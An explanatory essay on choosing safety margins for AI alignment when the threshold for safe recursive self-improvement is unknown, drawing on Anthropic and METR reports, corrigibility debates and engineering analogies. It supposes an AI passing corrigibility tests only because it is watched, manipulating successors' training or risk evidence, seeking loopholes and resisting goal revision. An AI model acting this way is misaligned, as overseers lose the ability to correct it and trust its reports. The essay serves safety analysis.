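# Safety margins for AI alignment when the required threshold is unknown

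## What is the alignment threshold, and why might it be unknown?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers intend. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of training models, finding their faults and training better ones. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, which could lead to *successors*, AI systems that an earlier AI system has largely designed or trained. If successors build better successors of their own, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*.

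Nobody expects the first AI that builds successors to be flawless, but some researchers hope it doesn't need to be. On this view, an AI that is close enough to what its developers want would try to repair its own flaws and build successors with fewer of them, so small errors would shrink with each generation. An AI that isn't close enough would build successors that inherit its flaws or make them worse. The *alignment threshold* is the level that separates these two cases. Developers who rely on this hope have to start above the threshold, but nobody yet knows how to find it.

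### How much of AI research AI already does

The alignment threshold is a practical question because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Research is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost roughly $18,000. However, people had picked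 the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

People are still better than AI models at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

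These are a company's figures about its own product. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that they came out days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has now provided an outside check, though one with large gaps. It spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR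 tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Lorica also reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories, and relies heavily on tasks that have clear answers. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the redaction notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

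People still run the process, so succession in the strict sense has not begun. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR and summed up one of its conclusions as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Views differ on how near succession is. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy, which covers progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),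 the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an earlier warning line.

Those lines concern the speed of research. Well-informed people with access to benchmark scores, which provide a record of that speed, still disagree about which side of the line Anthropic is on, and there is no comparable record for alignment.

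### The basin of attraction

The case for a threshold owes most to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI does not resist when its developers want to retrain it, change its goals or switch it off. Christiano argued that an AI that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately can still work out that the overseer wants the approximation improved. It will therefore help to improve it, and when it builds other agents it will prefer ones that share the overseer's preferences. A range of imperfect starting points then leads to the same outcome. In a passage quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025), Christiano compares AI systems that design other AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas others had pictured them on a balance beam.

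The term "basin of attraction" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A marble released anywhere inside the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom, but one released outside it rolls elsewhere. The basin is everything inside the rim. Here the bottom of the bowl is full alignment, and the basin is the range of starting points from which later generations move towards it.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out the conditions for an AI to stay inside the basin. The AI has to be willing to revise its own goals, and to stay willing after many revisions. This is hard because an AI that uses its present goals to decide whether to change them will always decide against it. The revisions have to aim at what people want, so the AI must already care about that, which requires some degree of alignment before the process starts. Each round of revision must also make net progress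 without taking the AI out of the basin. The essay treats this last condition as a large scientific research project, so a well-meaning AI that is bad at research could fail it.

The essay then tries to estimate the basin's size by listing what an AI would have to know to accept the argument for correcting itself. One item is that an AI takes its purpose from its makers because they made it. A model that learned to behave from human writing may fail to accept this, since it will tend to think of itself as a human would, with interests of its own. Making such a list is a sensible approach, but nobody knows how to work out the basin's size from it.

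### Threshold and margin on a scale from 0 to 1

*Starting alignment* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the first AI that builds successors does what its developers intend, with 1 as full alignment. The alignment threshold is the lowest starting alignment inside the basin. The *safety margin* is the distance between the level developers have achieved and the level they believe they need. (Engineers more often use a ratio, the safety factor, which is an object's strength divided by the greatest load they expect on it.) A single number is a simplification, because a system can be very honest but rather careless, and the basin may be wide in one of those directions and narrow in the other.

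Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.70 and that each generation doubles its distance from the threshold. If *a* is the alignment of one generation and *t* is the threshold, the next generation has alignment *t* + 2(*a* − *t*), limited to the range 0 to 1. A first system at 0.75 has successors at 0.80, 0.90 and 1. A first system at 0.69 has successors at 0.68, 0.66, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.38.

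The doubling is arbitrary, but any process with a threshold like this drifts most slowly near the threshold, where the outcome is most in doubt. If developers start at 0.69, alignment falls by only 0.01 in the first generation. If their test can err by 0.05 in either direction, they might measure no decline until the fourth successor.

If the threshold is uncertain, so is the safety margin. Developers who have reached an alignment level of 0.75 and believe the threshold is 0.60 think they have a margin of 0.15. If the threshold is actually 0.80, they are 0.05 short, and they may see no sign of this in the first system.

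### The dispute over how wide the basin is

Jeremy Gillen thinks the picture of a basin misleads people about how engineering works. His example is a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test it on a lake as often as he likes, but must then promise a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks and drag, which the builder fixes. When the tests come back clean, he has hardly begun the hard part, which is accounting for the difference between lake and ocean. Shipbuilders can do this because they have theories of waves, rust and metal that let them estimate stresses they cannot reproduce.

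Gillen argues that AI developers can test their systems but lack the theory to predict how those systems will behave in very different conditions. Their easiest fix for bad behaviour is to add examples of it to the training data and train against them. The behaviour goes away, but the developers don't learn whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. Conditions will be very different once an AI has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Someone who keeps good habits to please his parents may drop them when he first examines them, and watching him beforehand wouldn't have revealed this. Gillen says iteration runs "out of fuel" once it has fixed every detectable problem, before it reaches the ones that matter.

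Gillen argues that a corrigible AI can't warn its developers about most of the important changes it might undergo, because it is guessing about its own future just as they are. He thinks there is almost no chance that the corrigibility people wanted would survive those changes. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an informal method. He imagined designs in detail, counted the flaws that could pass every test and surface later, and formed what he calls a gut-level estimate. He concedes that someone who looks for flaws this way may collect many implausible ones.

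In the discussion under the essay, one commenter asked why there should be no middle ground, where an AI notices a problem and reports it before the problem changes its goals. Gillen granted that this could happen but expected most such changes to be abrupt. The reply was that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with long periods of suspicion along the way. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy but added that the stages can look like a slow build-up and then a crisis. If AI goals shift the way faith does, there is a warning period and the basin has some width.

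Roger Dearnaley, who wrote *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, also replied. He argued that iteration need not stop where unaided humans run out of ideas, because a nearly aligned AI does more of the work as it grows more capable. Convergence requires only that people and AI together fix errors faster than they add them. Gillen answered that some nearly aligned systems do correct themselves, but that their errors were never the dangerous ones. The dangerous error is a goal that the AI fully understands and sees no reason to change.

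The disagreement seems to depend on what kind of flaws survive training, and neither side has evidence on this. If most are mistakes by the AI's own standards, the basin of attraction around alignment is wide. If most are stable preferences for slightly the wrong thing, the basin is narrow, and a high score on any test is little evidence of whether a system is inside it.

Some researchers also question whether the overseer's preferences are a good target. Christiano's AI converges on what its overseer wants, but overseers can be wrong about what they ought to want. They have blind spots, they are influenced by the fashions of their time, and the AI itself will shape the society that forms their opinions. An AI that faithfully serves distorted preferences produces a distorted result. Expecting a good outcome therefore requires a second basin of attraction, around human values, in which people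 and AI together move towards better judgement even from a poor start. If this second basin is broad, other approaches to alignment can rely on it too, and corrigibility loses some of its special appeal.

The hopeful reply is that good reasoning habits correct themselves. A system that looks for mistakes, using its best current idea of what a mistake is, may remove them faster than it makes new ones, provided it starts with roughly sound habits and takes care. But people would have to be careful just when competition pushes them to hurry. Others dismiss the question, arguing that researchers should aim as close to human values as they can either way, and that a broad basin only means larger errors are tolerable. That is fair advice for a researcher, but a developer deciding when to stop preparing and begin needs to know how large an error is tolerable.

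### Why nobody can read the threshold off in advance

Engineers learned how much safety margin bridges need partly from bridges that collapsed. No AI has yet developed its successors without human help, so there are no successes or failures to show how well aligned an AI must be to do this safely. The record of current models is a poor substitute because people still catch errors between one Claude model and the next, so any improvement across generations reflects the work of both Claude and Anthropic's staff.

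People do not even agree on what the first system would have to withstand. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group Conitzer joined at an October 2026 event to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group's conditions were of very different kinds, including fewer cyber vulnerabilities, a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, and some assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer's explanation is that the members had different futures in mind. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that still works through computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people cannot follow at all. A starting alignment that is enough for a stronger version of today's AI could be far from enough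 for AI whose thinking people cannot follow.

Failures may also stay hidden. As Gillen points out about training, each patch can delete the evidence along with the behaviour. An AI at the level of a good researcher can also pass a test of corrigibility if it knows it is being tested. Many developers hope to catch problems by reading the AI's written reasoning. That would catch a plan, but it would be less effective against a habit the AI has not yet examined or a wish it has never had the means to pursue, because neither needs to appear in the text beforehand. A longer observation period, such as a wait before a new model is allowed to build more capable ones, helps only with flaws that surface during that time.

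Anthropic concedes much of this in *When AI builds itself*. It describes a future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", and accepts that people may fail to build the tools they need to know "which trendline we are actually on". Conitzer adds that leading models have already shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw them.

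The threshold may also change as AI becomes more capable. A more capable AI has more options, understands itself better and meets situations further from its training, so a flaw that did no harm in one generation may be decisive three generations later. Human help also becomes less effective over the same period. Conitzer compares people who supervise a far more capable AI to a dog whose owner wants its opinion on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on dinner, but not on the move.

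Suppose the invented rule from the earlier arithmetic still holds, but the threshold starts at 0.70 and rises by 0.05 with each generation. A first system at 0.74 has a margin of 0.04, and its successors reach 0.78, 0.81 and 0.82 before falling to 0.79 and 0.68. Alignment improves for three generations, which would reassure anyone watching, while the requirement is overtaking it. A system has to start at 0.75 or above to keep pace, so the true threshold is 0.75, but even a perfect measurement of what the first generation needed would have given 0.70. To find the true threshold, a developer must know how fast the requirement will rise, which depends on AI systems that do not exist yet.

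### What changes when people leave the process

While people remain involved, they can miss the alignment threshold and still recover. If they notice that a successor is worse, they can discard it and go back to the previous model. Conitzer considers a case where developers hand alignment research to an AI, start recursive self-improvement, and take no further part. The system they started with is either aligned or not, and from then on they can no longer affect what happens. Conitzer therefore sees fully automated alignment research as close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher is itself the last piece of alignment work that people do.

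He allows one exception, for an AI that could simulate human beings faithfully, since it could in effect go on consulting them. Nobody can currently simulate people that well. An imperfect simulation would rest on the AI's learned model of people, which is part of what the developers were trying to get right.

Someone who believes in the basin can accept all of this. Conitzer's yes-or-no distinction comes from applying a threshold to a continuous scale. Two systems with alignment scores of 0.71 and 0.69 are nearly the same on the day of the handover, but with a fixed threshold of 0.70 they have opposite outcomes. The basin makes the target larger, but it doesn't give anyone a second attempt.

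The handover may also happen without anyone deciding on it. Conitzer asks whether it still counts as human involvement if people only supply more hardware, or approve steps that the AI assures them are safe. Judges who decide on bail already find it hard to go against a simple risk score, even in a setting they know well. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it goes in. People can gradually leave the process this way, and the starting alignment that matters is whatever the system had when their approval stopped being a real check.

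## How are safety margins set in engineering and in current AI safety rules?

Developers who can't locate the alignment threshold could do what bridge builders do and aim for more than they think they need. Engineers have done this for well over a century, and some AI safety rules have adopted the idea. But engineers already have an estimate of the point of failure when they choose a margin. How far to trust the margin depends partly on whether that estimate comes from breaking samples of the same material or from something only loosely related.

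### Ratios and distances

A cable that breaks at 60 tonnes and should never have to carry more than 10 has a safety factor of six and a safety margin of 50 tonnes. For one cable these are two ways to state the same fact, but as general rules they give different results. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* uses the example of drivers who stay three seconds behind the car in front. Three seconds is about 42 metres at 50 km/h and about 83 metres at 100 km/h, so the gap grows with speed, as it would under a safety factor. A fixed margin of 42 metres would be enough at 50 km/h but too short at 100 km/h.

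A factor therefore suits errors that grow with the size of the thing, such as traffic that turns out 20% heavier than the planners expected. A fixed margin suits errors that stay about the same size, such as a gauge that can be wrong by two degrees. (Aircraft designers, who must build for 1.5 times the greatest expected load, use "margin of safety" for whatever strength remains beyond that.)

Safety factors work badly as multipliers on a scale that stops at 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers believe the alignment threshold is 0.60. A factor of 1.5 would have them aim for 0.90, but a factor of two would have them aim for 1.20, which is above the maximum. They could instead apply the factor to the shortfall from full alignment. A threshold of 0.60 means that the process tolerates a shortfall of 0.40, so a safety factor of four would allow a shortfall of 0.10, or a starting alignment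 of 0.90. This is closer to what a bridge engineer does, because the flaws act as the load and the tolerance acts as the strength. Both methods require knowing the threshold, and nobody does.

### What the extra strength is for

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories. Inherently safe design removes the hazard. Safety reserves include safety factors and margins. Safe fail limits the harm a system does when it fails. Procedural safeguards include inspections and training. Möller and Hansson think these methods are easier to understand if one separates risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

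Engineers add extra strength because the load may be heavier than they expected, or the material weaker. Their theory of how a structure fails may also be imperfect, the structure may fail in a way nobody has thought of, or somebody may make a mistake in the design. They can estimate probabilities for the load and the material by weighing lorries and breaking samples, but they can't do this for a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

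Many engineers have moved from safety factors to probabilistic design, in which they calculate the chance that something will fail and then strengthen it until that chance is low enough. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that engineers need both. Probabilities help them decide which dangers to tackle first and how much a given measure would help. But in most applications, too much is uncertain for the calculated probability of failure to be objective, so Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probabilities.

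That is mildly encouraging for alignment, where most of the danger is of this kind. A safety factor allows for the possibility that an estimate is badly wrong in ways nobody can list, but someone still has to produce the estimate it multiplies.

Safety factors can also distract engineers from larger dangers. Modern building codes use partial safety factors, which are separate multipliers for each type of load and each material. In 1993, as the European codes were arriving, the structural engineers Thorburn and MacArthur warned that too much emphasis on these factors disguises the greatest danger to the public, which they considered to be a gross error in design or construction. Hansson makes a related point in *Safe Design*, arguing that better watertight compartments on the Titanic did not justify carrying fewer lifeboats.

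According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, the real reserves of strength in most structures are unknown because most structures do not collapse. Hydraulic engineers know more about their pipes and spillways because they can watch them perform in service. Structural engineers know that their safety factors have usually been large enough, but not by how much. Similarly, if an AI built good successors, its developers would know only that its starting alignment had been above the threshold.

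### Where engineers get the failure point

The Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, hangs from four cables of steel wire. Its chief engineers, John Roebling and then his son Washington, planned cables about six times as strong as the load required. They could estimate the cables' failure point directly by pulling samples of wire until they snapped and multiplying the breaking load by the number of wires. They could then compare the result with the calculated weight of the deck and traffic.

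In 1878 Washington Roebling's staff discovered that J. Lloyd Haigh, the wire contractor for the Brooklyn Bridge, was showing inspectors good wire and then swapping it for wire they had rejected. Some of the bad wire was already in the cables, and nobody could take it out. Roebling calculated that the safety factor had fallen from six to about five, though some accounts give four. He added about 150 wires to each cable, which already had more than 5,000, and the bridge is still in use with the bad wire in it.

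Roebling hadn't planned for a dishonest contractor, but the safety factor covered the fraud because the damage was limited. The rejected wire was weaker than good wire but still steel, and only part of each cable was bad. Roebling could also estimate how much strength remained, because he understood what the cables had to do.

Engineers at plants that handle nuclear fuel have to prevent accidental chain reactions. They use k-effective, the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k-effective is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, while above 1 the reaction grows. This is the most similar of these cases to the alignment threshold, because a small difference in the starting point decides what happens over many generations, though here the safe side is below the threshold.

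The threshold is exactly 1 by definition, but engineers have to estimate the k-effective of a particular tank or storage rack, which they do with a computer program. They check the program against experiments in which physicists have brought real assemblies to a k-effective of exactly 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program gives an average of 0.995 for these experiments, which is 0.005 too low, and that the scatter in the results adds an uncertainty of 0.010. The engineers subtract both from 1, then subtract a further 0.05, known as the administrative margin, for errors that the comparison couldn't reveal. Their limit for the tank is 0.935.

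The first two deductions come from data, but the 0.05 is a judgement. US regulators use the same figure for spent fuel pools, where k-effective must normally stay at or below 0.95 after allowing for uncertainty. A margin this thin is defensible because physicists have done many such experiments and know how wrong the programs tend to be. Engineers also try to design the plant so that at least two unlikely and independent things must go wrong before a chain reaction is possible.

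Toxicologists usually can't test chemicals on people, so they set limits using animal experiments. They feed a chemical to animals, find the highest dose that does no visible harm, and divide it by 100. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this rule in 1954, and regulators still use a modified form of it. The usual explanation for the 100 is a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, the daily limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

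Here, toxicologists estimate the failure point from tests of the same chemical in a different species. The safety factor covers the step from the tested animals to people, and a developer would need a similar factor to go from tests of today's models to their successors. The factors of ten were a rough judgement at first, but toxicologists later checked them against chemicals with data on both animals and people, and found them reasonable for most. One exception was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, which harmed human embryos at doses far below those that affected rats.

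Thousands of chemicals that reach people in tiny amounts have never been tested on animals. Toxicologists assess many of them with the threshold of toxicological concern. In 1996 Ian Munro and colleagues gathered results for 613 chemicals and sorted them into three classes by chemical structure. For each class they took the 5th percentile of the no-effect doses, divided it by 100, and converted it to a daily amount for a 60-kilogram person. This gave limits of 1,800, 540 and 90 micrograms a day. Regulators may decide that an untested chemical needs no animal tests if people take in less than the limit for its class.

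The method works without toxicity data on the chemical itself because it uses extensive data on other chemicals and assumes that the new one resembles them. Toxicologists exclude some groups, such as heavy metals and certain very potent carcinogens, because they know the assumption fails for them. AI developers have no comparable collection of alignment thresholds.

The margins grow as the evidence gets further from what engineers want to protect. A margin of 5% is enough for k-effective because physicists have experiments at the threshold. The Roeblings, who tested samples of the same wire, wanted a factor of six. Toxicologists who test another species use a factor of 100, and those who test only other chemicals apply the same factor to a figure near the bottom of the range for those chemicals. On this pattern, developers who extrapolate from current models to their successors would need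 a very large margin, assuming they could measure alignment at all.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, named Castle Bravo, produced an explosion of 15 megatons, though the bomb's designers had expected about 6. The lithium in the fuel was about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 produces tritium when neutrons hit it, and that tritium feeds the fusion reaction, but they assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. The very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and released more neutrons.

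Fallout reached inhabited islands and the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. One crew member died later that year.

The Castle Bravo bomb was expected to yield 6 megatons and yielded 15, so even doubling the estimate to be safe would not have been enough. The designers' range of possible yields came from a model that left out the lithium-7 reaction, so estimating that model's quantities more carefully would not have widened the range to 15. The Brooklyn Bridge's engineers also did not account for bad wire, but it could weaken the cables only by a limited amount. At Castle Bravo, the omitted reaction set off others that added to the yield.

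A hidden flaw in an AI could resemble either case. A flaw that makes each generation of successors slightly worse at a task is like the bad wire, and a generous margin might absorb it. Gillen worries about a goal that surfaces only after an AI has changed a great deal, which is more like lithium-7. Tests of the present system might suggest a comfortable margin, but that estimate would be wrong because the tests didn't cover the flaw.

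### The compute buffer in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2023) included a numerical margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone could deliberately cause a catastrophe, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to a level for which its protections weren't ready.

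A company might train a model past the level of concern before noticing, because training is expensive to interrupt and good tests take time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning while the model was still below that level. It aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It would run the tests after every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months.

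In engineering terms, the 6x was a safety factor and the 4x was an inspection interval, which had to be smaller than the safety factor. Suppose the tests give a warning at 1 unit of effective compute, so the real danger begins at 6 units. A model at 0.99 units passes. The next test, at 3.96 units, gives a warning, and the company can still train about one and a half times further before it reaches the danger.

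The policy also dealt with margins that were too large. If a warning proved too cautious, with a buffer greater than 6x, Anthropic could design new tests, update the policy and continue.

A 6x buffer requires an estimate of how much more compute would turn a model that only just triggers a warning into a dangerous one. In an October 2024 review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't give confident ones. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

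Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in the second version of the policy, which came out that month. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the science of evaluation "is not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be. It kept the 4x interval between tests and extended the three-month interval to six months. It replaced the buffer with a requirement to argue that each model was sufficiently far from the dangerous level, which is still a margin but has no numerical size.

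When Anthropic tried to set this buffer, it could train models of different sizes, run the same tests on each, and see how abilities grew with effective compute. Developers can't do the same for alignment, because there is no known quantity they can increase by a factor of four and expect the model to become correspondingly more aligned.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no buffer either. It lists abilities and uses that call for stronger protection, along with the argument Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to make for each. Anthropic no longer promises to meet these standards regardless of what its competitors do. One entry concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic's main near-term concern is AI systems inside AI companies that could manipulate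 the training of their successors. Developers should make "a strong argument" that such systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

At first, the argument may rest mostly on what the AI can't do. As AI systems become more capable, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on internal monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage their users. This last kind of evidence concerns alignment, but the policy sets neither a level of alignment that a system must reach nor a safety margin above it.

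Another entry covers AI that can automate research or speed it up dramatically, the threshold that Anthropic has said it may imminently meet. Anthropic expects that such systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, so it wants developers to consider that the AI may have manipulated much of the evidence. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a margin harder to set. An engineer can allow for a gauge's usual error, but if an AI is trying to mislead, the error in its evidence need not stay within the range that earlier tests showed.

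### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly requires a safety margin from companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) described at the time as those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

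Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether each risk from a model is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires this margin to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The first is the sources of systemic risk, which may change through, for example, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The second is the risk assessments themselves, where signatories must consider factors such as "under-elicitation", meaning that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The third is the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations, which may, for example, be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

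The list closely resembles the engineers' reasons for adding strength. A model that improves after its assessment is like a load that grows, and a safeguard that someone can get around is like weak material. But the wording gives no number and no method for choosing one. Each company chooses its own margin and explains it in a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would stop holding. This could be useful because a company writing down those conditions might notice that it doesn't know how to detect them.

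This margin mostly measures how far a model is from having dangerous abilities. Companies must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. These tiers "are defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, are the closest the text comes to alignment, and companies may leave them out. Every signatory must assess four risks, and may not replace the tiers with another kind of criterion for any of them. One of the four is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A company could therefore meet the requirement for loss of control with a margin that measured only how far its model was from being able to escape control.

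Alignment can still affect the margin through the third item on the list, because companies may count training that makes a model behave more safely as a mitigation, and the margin must allow for mitigations that fail. The European Commission also requires companies to report how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models, and how they plan to use AI in further development over the next six months. Regulators would then learn that a model was helping to build its successor, but companies don't have to show a margin of alignment before using it that way.

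Both sets of rules concentrate on abilities, and there are practical reasons to do so. Testers can measure whether a model completes a task, but it is harder to tell whether a model behaves well because it is aligned or because it is being watched. Ability also matters more than good behavior if someone steals the model. In 2023 Anthropic noted that a thief could almost certainly remove a stolen model's safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost, so the company judged models by their underlying knowledge and abilities.

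But a capability margin only helps developers stop before they reach a dangerous level of capability, while an alignment margin would have to show that they had reached a high enough level of alignment to continue. Companies that use AI to build better AI intend to pass successive capability thresholds, and once they pass the last one at which they are willing to stop, their capability margin is zero. From then on, safety depends on alignment and whatever control people still have, and neither set of rules quantifies how much of either is enough.

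### Whether engineers' margins carry over to AI

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes what engineers know before they set a margin. He spent several years at a research firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did early-stage design himself and doesn't claim to be an expert. These engineers knew exactly what the device had to do and what conditions it would meet. They had a detailed model of how the tolerances of each component affected the performance of the whole, including the chance that parts would fail. They used this model to set margins and to plan backup parts and inspections.

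The engineers then checked the model by exposing the device to vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures and comparing their measurements with the model's predictions. A mismatch would mean they had left something out. This is the best protection against a surprise like Castle Bravo, because it gives engineers a chance to find the missing mechanism before it matters.

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting the practices of other engineering fields and wanted them to write long, detailed specifications. Byrnes doubts that this would work for an AI capable of founding and running a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because none existed yet. If developers can't say what the AI should do, they can't calculate how close it is to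 failing.

Byrnes still considers the solar probe engineers' practices the bare minimum for a project that has to succeed the first time. The probe had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and AI systems will have to behave well the first time they get an opportunity to take power permanently. Perhaps a specification could cover an AI's motivations instead of its actions, but Byrnes says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

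If he is right, AI developers can't simply copy a number from engineering. An aircraft's safety factor of 1.5 covers the uncertainty left after designers have studied the wing closely, and it would mean very little for a system whose designers had no such understanding. Toxicology is a partial counterexample. Toxicologists chose the hundredfold factor without knowing how each chemical causes harm, and it has worked reasonably well because they could compare effects in animals and people many times. A long record of comparing test results with real outcomes can therefore make up for some missing theory, but alignment research has no such record yet.

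One commenter under the essay thought Byrnes had framed the problem too broadly. The commenter argued that AI developers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of hack 99.99% of the time, just as engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes pointed out that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a dry indoor track and fail almost every time on a cold, wet road at high speed, which is the same problem Gillen illustrates with the ship tested on a lake. The commenter's approach seems useful while people give AI systems narrow pieces of research to do. It offers much less assurance about an AI that chooses what to research, because developers can't test it in advance on choices nobody has thought of.

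Another commenter pointed to the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose methods begin with the outcomes that must not happen and the conditions that could lead to them. For example, if a device must not be struck by lightning, an engineer can design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm, without having to specify everything it should do. Byrnes had considered a similar objection in the essay, that developers need only specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law. He answered that nobody knows how to give an engineer's level of assurance for that either. A clever AI would look for loopholes in a list of prohibitions, and developers don't know how to make sure that it follows the spirit of the list.

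A more promising reply was that developers won't have to trust a single AI. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre are aligned, the problem becomes one of building a reliable whole from unreliable parts, and engineers and institutions already know something about how to do that. The commenter admitted that someone still has to oversee the systems doing the overseeing. The argument also depends on how similar the systems' failures are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three AI reviewers misses a dangerous flaw in a successor one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the two extra reviewers add nothing, and all three miss it one time in ten.

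## How large must a margin be when the threshold is uncertain?

If developers had an estimate of the alignment threshold and some idea of how wrong it might be, they could calculate how far above the estimate to aim to keep the risk at a level they accept. Structural engineers have set safety margins this way for decades. For alignment, the calculation gives a modest margin if developers know the threshold to within a few hundredths, and otherwise a margin too large to achieve.

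### The failure probability

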